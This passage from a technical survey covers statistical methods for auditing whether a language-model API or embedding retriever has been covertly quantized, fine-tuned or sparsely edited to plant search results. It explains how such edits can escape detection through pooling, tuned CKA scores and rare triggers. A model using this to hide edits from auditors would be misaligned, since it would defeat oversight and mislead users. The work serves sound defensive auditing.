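The false-alarm rate stayed between 4% and 7% for all eight models, close to the nominal 5%. For the 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B, power was no higher than the false-alarm rate, so the test could not detect the copy.

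The fine-tuning experiment is the most relevant to edited models. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, either from the same Wikipedia task or from an unrelated set of programming exercises, and tested both versions on Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), power was already above 50% in both cases. They conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of input.

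This result suggests that an auditor might detect an edit without probing its targets, but the evidence is only indirect because targeted edits are much narrower than full fine-tuning. The result also means that a sensitive test will flag most legitimate fine-tunes.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested nine companies' versions of four Llama models, 31 commercial endpoints in all. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and counted an endpoint as failing only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit official models. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from the official version as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model.

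Gao and colleagues also compared MMD with accuracy on programming problems. The two were moderately related (*R*² = 0.392). Some pairs of models had a high MMD but similar accuracy, often because both nearly always failed, in different ways.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous monitoring. The system sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers to vectors, and compares them with earlier ones by energy distance, a close relative of MMD that uses distances in place of a kernel. In controlled trials, it detected a new model version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next check. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, took 18 checks to detect.

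One real alarm, concerning the provider Parasail, was correct but had an innocent cause. Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

### The rank-based uniformity test and DiFR

Two methods from 2025 get more information from each request to the provider by using the reference model more heavily. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer per prompt from the provider and 100 from the reference model. They score each answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its tokens fall, then rank the provider's answer among the 100. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. The test flags a difference if the ranks over 100 prompts are spread too unevenly.

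Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that sends only some requests to an altered model. Averaged over all possible shares of such requests, the rank test's power to detect a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for MMD. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. The rank test detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, whether the examples were harmless or harmful instructions.

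A small formatting change can strongly affect MMD's kernel, as Zhu and colleagues found in their audit of real providers. MMD flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials. The same problem could occur with a retriever if one copy added a standard prefix to each query and the other didn't.

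*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the randomness instead of averaging over it. A language model picks each token using random numbers. If the provider and the auditor start from the same seed, which fixes those numbers, more than 98% of their tokens agree. Where the tokens differ, the auditor measures how much higher the reference model scored its own token than the provider's.

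A second version of DiFR compares the models' activations, the internal vectors they compute while producing an answer. Both sides compress these vectors with the same random projection, and the auditor measures the distance between the results. This version distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly with 2 tokens, while the first version needed about 300. Matching tokens give no direct evidence about the computation behind them, since activations can differ even when the tokens match.

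### From sampled text to fixed vectors

A language model can give many answers to one prompt, and Gao and colleagues' test compares the spread of those answers, but an embedding model returns one vector per text. Wang and Tallent found no difference between repeated runs under matched conditions, so ten requests for the same text give ten copies of one vector. An auditor with a budget of 250 requests should therefore use 250 different probes rather than 25 probes ten times each.

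The rank test would no longer work after this change because all 100 reference results would be identical. The suspect model's result would either tie with them or rank first or last. The test would therefore only check for exact equality, and a rounding difference would be enough for the model to fail.

MMD and the permutation test can be used on embedding models, with a Gaussian kernel on vectors instead of one that counts matching tokens. The randomness then comes from the choice of probes. The second version of DiFR carries over most directly, because the distance it measures between activations is a compressed form of displacement. The auditor doesn't need a seed or access to internal activations, because an embedding model's output is the vector.

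### When pooling the vectors hides an edit

The simplest way to apply MMD to a retriever is to pool all the vectors from each model and compare the two collections. This can fail completely when an edit changes which queries get which vectors. Suppose customers ask how to reset a password exactly as often as they ask how to get a refund. The reference model gives the first query the vector *u* and the second the vector *v*. An edit swaps the vectors, so people who ask about passwords get the refund page and vice versa.

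The pooled collections are identical because each contains *u* and *v* equally often. MMD is therefore exactly zero for every kernel, and even a test that can detect any difference between distributions would miss the edit, however many probes it used. The edit changed which texts map to which vectors, and pooling discards that information.

A real edit is unlikely to make a perfect swap, but pooling also weakens the signal from ordinary edits. Suppose an edit moves the embeddings of a fraction ε of the texts and leaves the rest unchanged. With a Gaussian kernel, the pooled MMD² is at most 2ε², because the two distributions differ only in that fraction. If the edit affects one text in 1,000, this bound is 0.000002. The number of probes needed to detect the edit rises steeply as ε shrinks.

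Pooling also adds noise because the standard permutation test gives each model its own independent sample of probes, so the auditor compares different texts as well as different models. At a typical cosine similarity of 0.3, the squared distance between unrelated texts is about 1.4, over a thousand times the square of a 0.036 displacement.

### Testing pairs and displacements

The remedy is to keep each text with its vector and compare the distributions of pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) and (*x*, *g*(*x*)). Gretton and colleagues give a special case that makes the effect easy to calculate. If the kernel is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, then

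$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2,$$

where *p_i* and *q_i* are the probabilities of outcome *i* under the two models. With pooled vectors, both outcomes in the swapped example have probability 1/2 under both models, and the sum is 0. With pairs there are four outcomes. The reference model produces (password, *u*) and (refund, *v*), each with probability 1/2, and the edited model produces (password, *v*) and (refund, *u*). Every term is (1/2)², so MMD² is 1.

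*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) uses the same property to test whether two variables are independent. It compares real pairs of observations with pairs in which one side has been shuffled. Shuffling doesn't change the distribution of either side, so any difference that MMD finds must come from the pairing.

Gao and colleagues' kernel already works on prompt-answer pairs, since it is zero for answers from different prompts. An auditor of a retriever could use the same rule on a fixed list of probes. If the two models receive different probes, few texts will occur in both samples, so it is better to multiply the vector kernel by a second kernel that measures text similarity. The ordinary permutation test remains valid for such independent samples of pairs.

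Using the same probes for both models is simpler and removes the variation between texts. For a single probe, each model's distribution is just one vector, and the formula for MMD² becomes

$$k(f(x),f(x))+k(g(x),g(x))-2k(f(x),g(x))=2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta(x)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For small displacements this is approximately δ(*x*)²/σ², so Gao and colleagues' test, applied to a model with fixed outputs, is essentially a test of the average squared displacement. In the swapped example, if *u* and *v* have a cosine of 0.3, both queries have a displacement of 1.18, which is too large to come from rounding. For an edit that affects a share ε of texts, the average of the expression above can be as high as 2ε. If one text in 1,000 is affected, this maximum is 0.002, a thousand times the limit for pooled vectors. Detection still depends on the probes including an affected text.

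The permutation test no longer works with this design. Exchanging the two vectors of a probe leaves their distance unchanged, so every shuffle gives the same test statistic and the p-value is always 1. Collecting several copies of the vector from each model would not help, because the test would then flag any consistent difference, however small, including one from rounding.

The auditor needs another baseline, such as the displacements of models known to be honest. For example, the auditor could run a two-sample test comparing the suspect model's displacements with those of an official 4-bit copy on a separate set of probes. Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds similarly, by running the correct model on different graphics processors and with different software, and treating the resulting spread as normal. For one of their models, an honest implementation differed from the others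 about as much as a version that stored some intermediate values in 8 bits. They left that implementation out of the main baseline because including it would have made real changes of that size much harder to detect.

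## The case for representation-similarity measures

Displacement depends on the axes a model uses for its vectors. Suppose a publisher reverses the sign of every number a retriever outputs. Every probe then has the maximum displacement of 2, but all the cosines between texts are unchanged and every search returns the same results. Representation-similarity measures avoid this problem because they compare how each model arranges its vectors relative to one another, and a retriever's rankings depend only on that arrangement.

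In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) explain why models can differ in this way. The training objectives of embedding models usually depend only on distances or dot products, so rotating or reflecting the whole space leaves the training loss unchanged. When they retrained a film recommender on fresh data, they had to align the new vectors with the old ones by a rotation before using both sets together to find similar films. Like rotation, multiplying every vector by the same positive number doesn't change the rankings if the retriever ranks by cosine.

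Unlike a benchmark, these measures need no list of relevant passages. Some also work when the two models' vectors have different numbers of components, which makes displacement undefined.

### CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbor overlap

Let *X* be a table whose *n* rows are the reference model's vectors for the probes, and let *Y* be the same table for the suspect model. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centered kernel alignment for comparing neural networks. The linear version starts from the dot products between all pairs of probes, *K* = *XX*ᵀ for the reference model and *L* = *YY*ᵀ for the suspect. It centers both tables, which has the same effect as subtracting each model's average vector from all its vectors. The score is the cosine between the centered tables, with each table read as one long list of numbers:

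$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the two centered tables are proportional. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain that linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. It also ignores a shift of all the vectors by the same amount, which is a drawback here because such a shift changes the cosines and can change the rankings.

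Orthogonal Procrustes distance first finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings the two sets of vectors as close together as possible, and then measures what is left:

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F,$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. There is no need to search for *Q*. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, gives *X*ᵀ*Y* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and the best choice is *Q* = *UV*ᵀ. Procrustes distance ignores rotations and reflections but not rescaling, which doesn't matter once all vectors have length 1. Each probe also has its own residual,

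$$r(x)=\|f(x)Q-g(x)\|,$$

which is its displacement after alignment. Rotation doesn't affect cosines, so the earlier bound on score changes still holds, with *r*(*q*) + *r*(*d*) in place of δ(*q*) + δ(*d*).

Nearest-neighbor overlap compares search results directly. If *N_f*(*q*) and *N_g*(*q*) are the sets of the top *k* passages for a query under the two models, their Jaccard index is

$$J_k(q)=\frac{|N_f(q)\cap N_g(q)|}{|N_f(q)\cup N_g(q)|}.$$

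Replacing one passage in a top-five list gives an index of 4/6, or 0.67, and replacing all five gives 0. The index doesn't change after any movement that leaves the same passages in the list, even in a different order. If Mars and Jupiter traded places in the planet example, the top-two overlap would still be 1. Rank similarity, another measure in Klabunde and colleagues' survey, gives more weight to passages near the top and would fall to 0.44.

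### How CKA responds to a sparse edit

Suppose an edit moves a fraction ε of the probes by a distance δ each and leaves the rest in place. To keep the algebra short, assume that the vectors have length 1, average to zero and spread evenly over *D* dimensions, and that *n* is much larger than *D*.

*K* and *L* then differ only in the rows and columns of the edited texts, which contain about 2ε of all the entries. If an edited text moves by the vector *d*, its dot product with an unedited text *x* changes by *d*·*x*. The square of this change is δ²/*D* on average, while the average squared entry of *K* is 1/*D*. Over the whole table, therefore,

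$$\frac{\|L-K\|_F^2}{\|K\|_F^2}\approx 2\varepsilon\delta^2.$$

The cosine between the two tables falls by half of this ratio, apart from terms of order ε², so

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\approx\varepsilon\,\delta^2.$$

If one probe in 10,000 moves by a distance of 1, CKA falls by 0.0001, and the score still rounds to 1.000 at three decimals. Moving the probe to an unrelated position, at right angles to the old one, lowers CKA by 0.0002. A displacement of 0.036, like the one in the planet example, lowers it by about one part in eight million.

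Numerical noise can easily hide losses of this size. If BF16 rounding moves every vector by 0.0063 in an unrelated direction, the same formula with ε = 1 gives a loss of 0.00004. If an edit affects one text in 10,000, that text's vector would have to move by more than 0.63 to lower the score as much.

The formula can also give very different changes the same score. CKA falls by 0.01 whether every text moves by 0.1 or one text in 100 moves by 1.

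Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the general formula replaces δ² with the average of *d*ᵀΣ*d* over the edited texts, divided by ‖Σ‖_F², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference vectors. An edit that moves embeddings along a direction in which ordinary texts vary a lot lowers the similarity score more than the simple formula predicts. The score hardly falls if ordinary texts vary little in that direction, however many texts the edit affects.

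### An example with 10,000 queries

For example, a company might have 10,000 customer queries, 2,500 on each of four topics. The reference model gives each query a vector of two numbers: (1, 0) for refunds, (0, 1) for passwords, (−1, 0) for deliveries and (0, −1) for invoices. Passages on each topic lie close to that topic's queries. The suspect model moves one refund query to the passwords position and also rotates the whole space, including the passages, by a quarter turn.

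The table compares the measures on this example. It includes PNKA, a relative of CKA from *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023), which gives each text its own score. This score is the cosine between the text's row in *K* and its row in *L*, and it needs no alignment.

| Measure | All queries | Edited query | Each other query |
|---|---|---|---|
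| CKA | 0.9998 | n/a | n/a |
| Displacement | 1.4143 (mean) | 2.0000 | 1.4142 |
| Residual after alignment | 0.0002 (mean) | 1.4141 | 0.0001 |
| PNKA | 0.9998 (mean) | 0.0002 | 0.9999 |
| Top-five overlap | 0.9999 (mean) | 0 | 1 |

Plain displacement is large for every query because of the rotation. After alignment, the edited query's residual is about 14,000 times that of any other query. PNKA and the overlap also distinguish it from the others. But the averages of all three measures are as uninformative as CKA, so an auditor has to look at the individual values.

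Alignment works less well with few probes. With two queries per topic instead of 2,500, the best rotation turns about 8 degrees toward the edited query. That query's residual falls to 1.31, and the seven unedited queries now have residuals of 0.14. With fewer probes than dimensions, alignment can hide an edit completely. If the probe vectors are mutually perpendicular and an edit moves one of them to an unused perpendicular direction, the dot products between different probes all stay at zero, and a rotation removes the difference. The auditor should therefore estimate *Q* from many more ordinary texts than the vectors have dimensions.

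Maystre and colleagues show that if the dot products in the two models differ by η in root mean square, the average squared residual after alignment is at most √(2D)·η, where D is the number of dimensions. Some sets of vectors reach this limit. For 768 dimensions and η = 0.001, the limit is 0.039, which corresponds to a typical residual of 0.2. A larger typical residual would prove that the similarities between texts had changed by more than 0.001. Because the bound applies to the average, it limits the residual of a single text much less tightly.

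### Whether the measures track changes in behavior

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether similarity measures respond to changes that affect what a model can do and not to other changes. In one test, they deleted principal components, the directions along which a layer's vectors vary, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the weakest. They counted a deletion as detectable once the measured difference was larger than that caused by training the same network from another random seed.

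CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the vectors had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). Procrustes distance detected the change after about 85% had been deleted, when accuracy was 70%. A third measure, based on canonical correlations, detected it after only about 55%, but was too sensitive to the random seed. By this measure, the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

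Ding and colleagues then measured how well each distance predicted differences in accuracy across large sets of models. The table gives some of their rank correlations, where 1 means that the distance and the difference in accuracy rank the models in the same order.

| What varied between models | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 |
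| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 |
| Both training seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 |

Procrustes was the more consistent of the two measures, though neither was much use in the last two tests. Ding and colleagues explain CKA's weakness by comparing two sets of vectors that vary along the same directions by different amounts. Squared Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences between those amounts, while CKA depends on fourth powers of the amounts themselves, so the strongest few directions dominate it. CKA could therefore miss an edit confined to a weak direction, even if the edit affected many texts.

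Later tests have not produced an overall winner. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) covers images, text and graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used it to compare new measures with 24 existing ones and describes performance as very task-dependent. The models in the benchmark's prediction tests were trained separately from ten different seeds, and Ding and colleagues' models also differed broadly. Good results on such models are weak evidence that a measure can detect a change that affects only a few inputs.

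### When CKA is misleading

CKA can also fall sharply when little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when some of the points move together in one direction. If a single point *x* among *n* moves further and further away, CKA approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|x\|^2}{\operatorname{mean}\|x_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{p},$$

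where *p* is the effective number of dimensions in which the original points vary. With 10,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers, all of length 1, the limit is at most about 0.003, even though 9,999 points have not moved.

This is consistent with the earlier result that CKA barely responds to one changed text, because in the theorem the point can move any distance, whereas two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. If an auditor compares a retriever's raw outputs, a single very long vector could still lower CKA, even though cosine ranking ignores length. The auditor should therefore scale the vectors to length 1 first.

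Moving a larger group of points changes CKA at shorter distances. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, although the distances between points within each cube stayed the same.

Davari and colleagues also showed that a network can be trained to produce a chosen CKA pattern. They reshaped the map of CKA scores between all pairs of layers in an image classifier to resemble pictures such as a Christmas tree and a sword, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. An auditor compares two models rather than the layers of one, but someone who knew that the auditor relied on CKA might be able to tune an edited model in a similar way. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and urge particular caution with open-source pretrained models, because users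 may not know how those models were produced.

The number of probes matters as well. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that the standard estimate of CKA approaches 1 when the vectors have many more components than there are samples, even if both sets of vectors are random. For two unrelated sets with *D* components each, an approximation they quote simplifies to

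$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{D}{D+n+1}.$$

For unrelated vectors with 1,024 components, the similarity score is 0.91 with 100 probes and 0.09 with 10,000. A debiased version, which leaves out each text's similarity to itself, stays near zero for such vectors, though it can be slightly negative.

An auditor also has to state which version of CKA produced a score. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) found 12 versions in the code of five research projects. The versions gave widely different scores for the same data, and there was no simple way to convert between them.

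Some versions of CKA replace the dot product with a Gaussian kernel. A narrow kernel concentrates on close neighbors, which may help detect a sparse edit, but a typical edited text still changes the score by an amount of order 1/*n* because each text contributes only one row and one column to the table. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that such a version was more sensitive to individual images but needed 30,000 images for a stable score, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA.

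### Small differences and neighbor lists

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, proved how CKA and neighbor overlap respond to small differences between two models. They split the change in the distances between texts into two parts. The first is a smooth stretching that keeps all distances in the same order, and the second is an irregular residual. If the residual has standard deviation σ and the stretched distances have an overall spread ς, then for large samples

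$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{stretch}}}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\varsigma^2}},$$

where CKA_stretch is the score that the stretching alone would give. A residual one-tenth as large as the spread lowers the score by only 0.5%. The theorem assumes independent noise in every distance, which a sparse edit doesn't produce, but in both cases the loss grows with the square of the change.

Stretching has a more direct effect on CKA. Two models can rank all distances in the same order, and so return identical search results, yet have a CKA well below 1. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen when two models learn the same relation with different training objectives. A low CKA is therefore not proof that any ranking changed.

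Such stretching does not affect neighbor overlap, which changes only when a passage crosses the boundary between places *k* and *k* + 1. Shi and colleagues show that the expected share of replaced neighbors is roughly the expected number of passages pushed out across that boundary, divided by *k*. A tiny movement next to the boundary can therefore change the overlap more than a large movement far from it.

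This makes overlap prone to false alarms. If rounding swapped Jupiter and Saturn, which nearly tie in the planet example, the top-two overlap would fall from 1 to 1/3 without any edit to the model. False alarms are more likely in larger collections, because adding passages shrinks the score gaps between neighboring ranks. An auditor can reduce them by checking the residuals of the texts involved, or by ignoring swaps between passages whose scores were nearly equal.

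### Comparisons of embedding models for retrieval

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024), Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues compared 19 embedding models by both CKA and search results. They used five datasets from the BEIR benchmark, with collections of 3,600 to 171,000 documents. For each dataset, they averaged the overlap between two models' top ten results over 25 queries. CKA was high for most pairs of models, but most overlaps were below 0.5.

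For example, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the open model SFR-Embedding-Mistral produced highly similar vectors, as measured by CKA. The overlap between their top ten results reached about 0.6 on smaller datasets but was only 0.18 on TREC-COVID, the largest, or about three shared passages out of ten. Caspari and colleagues conclude that representational similarity may not give the full picture when only the first few results matter. Three other models, bge-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large, were close by both measures.

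These models were trained separately, so they differ far more than a retriever and its edited copy would. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) provides a closer comparison. Chan, Chen and colleagues took pairs of language models in which one had received extra reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and turned both into embedding models with the same training recipe. On three groups of benchmarks, average scores differed by at most 0.67 points within each of four pairs. CKA showed that the overall geometry stayed much the same, while nearest-neighbor overlap showed that local neighborhoods changed. Honest training can therefore change neighbor lists without much effect on CKA or benchmark scores.

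### Which measure to use

For a sparse edit, the most useful of these measures is each probe's residual after Procrustes alignment. It detects movement that leaves the rankings unchanged, doesn't depend on near-ties, and identifies the text that moved. The auditor should examine the largest residuals rather than the average, then use neighbor overlap to check whether the movement changed any search results. Overlap alone can miss an edit that promotes a planted passage if the auditor's collection doesn't contain that passage.

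CKA and the total Procrustes distance are better suited to detecting broad drift, in which most texts move. Procrustes is safer when both models' vectors have the same number of components, because it responds more to changes along directions in which the vectors vary little. Debiased CKA also works when the numbers differ. Neither measure can distinguish a small movement of every text from a large movement of a few, but the distribution of residuals can.

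The preference for residuals is based on geometry, not on trials with edited retrievers, which neither Caspari and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues included. The auditor can also compute residuals only for texts embedded with both models. In the customer-query example, the edit was easy to find because the affected query was among the 10,000 probes.

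## The case that random probing misses sparse edits

If the edited query had not been among the 10,000 probes, none of the measures would have found anything. The odds of drawing an affected text at random are easy to calculate, and they support skeptics of behavioral testing. How strongly they support them depends on how clearly an affected probe stands out from the rest and how narrow an edit can be.

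### The chance of drawing an affected probe

In the best case for the auditor, unaffected probes do not change at all, so a single changed vector proves that there was an edit. Each random probe misses the affected texts with probability 1 − ε, and *n* independent probes all miss them with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\approx 1-e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

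This reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/ε, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0.

| Probes | ε = 1 in 1,000 | ε = 1 in 10,000 | ε = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | over 99.999% | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 63% |
| Needed for 95% | 2,995 | 29,956 | 2,995,731 |

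Under these assumptions, no statistic can detect an edit more often than the table shows, apart from false alarms it would also raise on an unedited model. A sample without an affected text produces the same outputs whether or not someone edited the model.

By the same formula, if none of *n* random probes has changed, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 probes, this limit is 0.03%. A search service with a million queries a day could pass such an audit and still return planted results for 300 of them.

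If the probes come from the same source as the users' queries, an edit that the auditor is unlikely to trigger is also unlikely to affect a typical user. At ε = 1 in 1,000,000, a company that handles 10,000 queries a day would see an affected one about every 100 days. This limits the total harm, but the affected query could still come from the one person the editor was targeting.

Published edits of retrievers have side effects, so they do not fit the best case. The one-question edit to Contriever affected at least 2% of FEVER's queries, and at ε = 0.02 about 150 random probes would have a 95% chance of including a changed query. Skeptics answer that these side effects are small, and that an auditor can use them only if honest copies of the model do not change by as much. ε then has to count only the texts that move further than they would in an honest copy, and it may again be tiny.

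### Why a pooled MMD test needs far more probes

Comparing the two models' pooled vectors by MMD makes the problem much harder. Let *H* be the distribution of the affected texts' old vectors and *G* that of their new ones. The suspect model's distribution is then *B* = *A* + ε(*G* − *H*), and

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B)=\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(H,G).$$

If ε falls by a factor of 10, the signal falls by a factor of 100.

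*Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) shows that when the two distributions are equal, the variance of the MMD² estimate shrinks as 1/*n*², so the noise, measured by its standard deviation, shrinks as 1/*n*. The signal stands out only if ε² is large compared with 1/*n*, so *n* has to grow as 1/ε².

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, found the same scaling. They let the contaminated share ε of one distribution shrink as *h*/√*N*, where *N* is the total sample size and *h* is a constant. As *N* grows, the power of their test converges to a value that depends on *h* and approaches 1 only as *h* grows. Their test combines several kernels, typically with bandwidths from half to twice the median distance, and it was more powerful than single-kernel tests in their simulations. But combining kernels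 reduces only the constant factor in the required sample size, which still grows as 1/ε².

For a rough estimate, suppose that unrelated texts have cosines around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the median heuristic, their kernel similarities are around 0.61 with a standard deviation of about 0.043. If an edit moves a group of nearly identical queries to an unrelated place, MMD² is 2(1 − 0.61)ε², or about 0.79ε². Under Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's variance formula, the MMD² estimate has a standard deviation of about √8 × 0.043/*n* = 0.12/*n*, which puts the 5% threshold near 0.20/*n*. MMD² reaches this threshold, giving a power of about one half, when *n* is about 0.25/ε².

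For the three values of ε in the table, that means 250,000, 25 million and 250 billion probes. A 50% chance of drawing at least one affected probe requires only about 700, 7,000 and 700,000 probes.

In one experiment, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya compared 100 images of the handwritten digits 1, 2 and 3 with 100 images of 1, 2 and 8, so a third of the distribution differed. By the 1/ε² rule, they would need about 11 million images per sample to reach the same power if only one image in 1,000 differed.

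The 1/ε² rule has exceptions, however. Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal (2024), in *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*, studied how to tell whether a blood sample contains a few cells of a rare type. If the rare cells' measurements overlap with those of ordinary cells, the smallest detectable share of rare cells in a sample of *n* cells shrinks as 1/√*n*, even for a tester who knows both distributions exactly. If some rare cells fall where ordinary cells never do, it shrinks as 1/*n*, because a fixed number of rare cells is enough for detection however large the sample is.

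Pooled embeddings usually belong to the overlapping case. If an edit sends a password query to the refund page, the query's vector lands among those of genuine refund queries, where its position is not unusual. But the query's displacement can be far larger than any caused by rounding, so displacements belong to the easier case. Switching from pooled vectors to displacements therefore helps more than any choice of kernel.

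### Six affected probes for a sign-flip test

Comparing displacements requires a baseline from honest models. A sign-flip test avoids this requirement by using the direction of each change as well as its size. For each probe, the auditor computes the change Δ(*x*) = *g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*), then adds up all the changes and measures the length of the sum. If the changes are only symmetric noise, each is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The auditor can therefore repeatedly flip their signs at random, recompute the length and count how often it reaches the observed value.

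Suppose that *k* probes are affected, that all of them move by the same amount in the same direction, and that the others do not move. Of the 2ᵏ ways to assign signs to the *k* changes, only all-plus and all-minus give a sum as long as the observed one. The p-value is therefore

$$p=\frac{2}{2^k}=2^{1-k}.$$

With five affected probes it is 0.0625, just too high for a 5% test, and with six it is 0.031.

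The number of affected probes in a random sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean *n*ε. The chance of drawing at least six reaches 95% when the mean is 10.5, so the auditor needs about 10.5/ε probes. For the three values of ε, this is 10,500, 105,000 and 10.5 million. That is 3.5 times as many as it takes to draw a single affected probe.

The loss is much greater with fewer probes. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 probes has a 63% chance of containing at least one affected text but only a 0.06% chance of containing at least six.

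The calculation also assumes that the changes to the vectors point in similar directions. This is plausible if an edit pulls many phrasings of one question toward the same passage. If it sends six unrelated questions to six unrelated pages, the changes may be nearly at right angles to one another. Flipping their signs then hardly alters the length of their sum, so the test has almost no power. Legitimate fine-tuning can cause a false alarm by shifting most vectors slightly in a common direction.

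### When honest drift hides the affected probes

Suppose now that every probe moves, because the publisher also fine-tuned or quantized the model. The auditor measures displacements in honest copies, subtracts their average from each of the suspect model's displacements and divides by their standard deviation. If the honest scores follow a bell curve and an edit raises the affected ones by μ standard deviations, the two hypotheses for a score *X* are

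$$H_0: X\sim N(0,1),\qquad H_1: X\sim(1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1)+\varepsilon\,N(\mu,1).$$

Statisticians call this a sparse-mixture problem. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, considered uses such as detecting the early effects of a biological weapon, when only a few districts report slightly more illness than usual.

They write the share of affected observations as ε = *n*^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2*r* ln *n*). When β = 1, about one observation is affected, and when β = 1/2, about √*n* are. When *r* = 1, an affected observation lies about as far out as the largest of *n* honest ones. Earlier work by Ingster had found a sharp boundary between what is possible and what is not:

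$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\big)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1.\end{cases}$$

If *r* is above ρ*(β), both of the best test's error rates approach zero as *n* grows. If *r* is below it, no test does better than guessing.

As β approaches 1, so does ρ*. One edited probe among 10,000 must therefore stand out by about

$$\sqrt{2\ln 10{,}000}\approx 4.3$$

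standard deviations. Among a million probes the figure is 5.3. These are limits for large samples, and a practical test needs more. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% with 10,000 probes, an auditor who looks only at the largest score has to set the threshold at 4.4. An affected probe shifted by 4.3 would cross it slightly less than half the time. For a 95% chance, the shift would have to be about 6.1.

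The boundary also shows how many probes the auditor needs for a given shift. When μ is small, the formula simplifies to

$$n\approx\frac{e^{-\mu^2}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

so the 1/ε² rule returns. When μ is large, *n* falls toward 1/ε. The table gives the smallest number of probes at which detection is possible in theory.

| Shift μ | ε = 1 in 1,000 | ε = 1 in 10,000 | ε = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
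| 1 | 370,000 | 37 million | 370 billion |
| 2 | 18,000 | 1.8 million | 18 billion |
| 3 | 1,400 | 34,000 | 120 million |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10,500 | 2.9 million |

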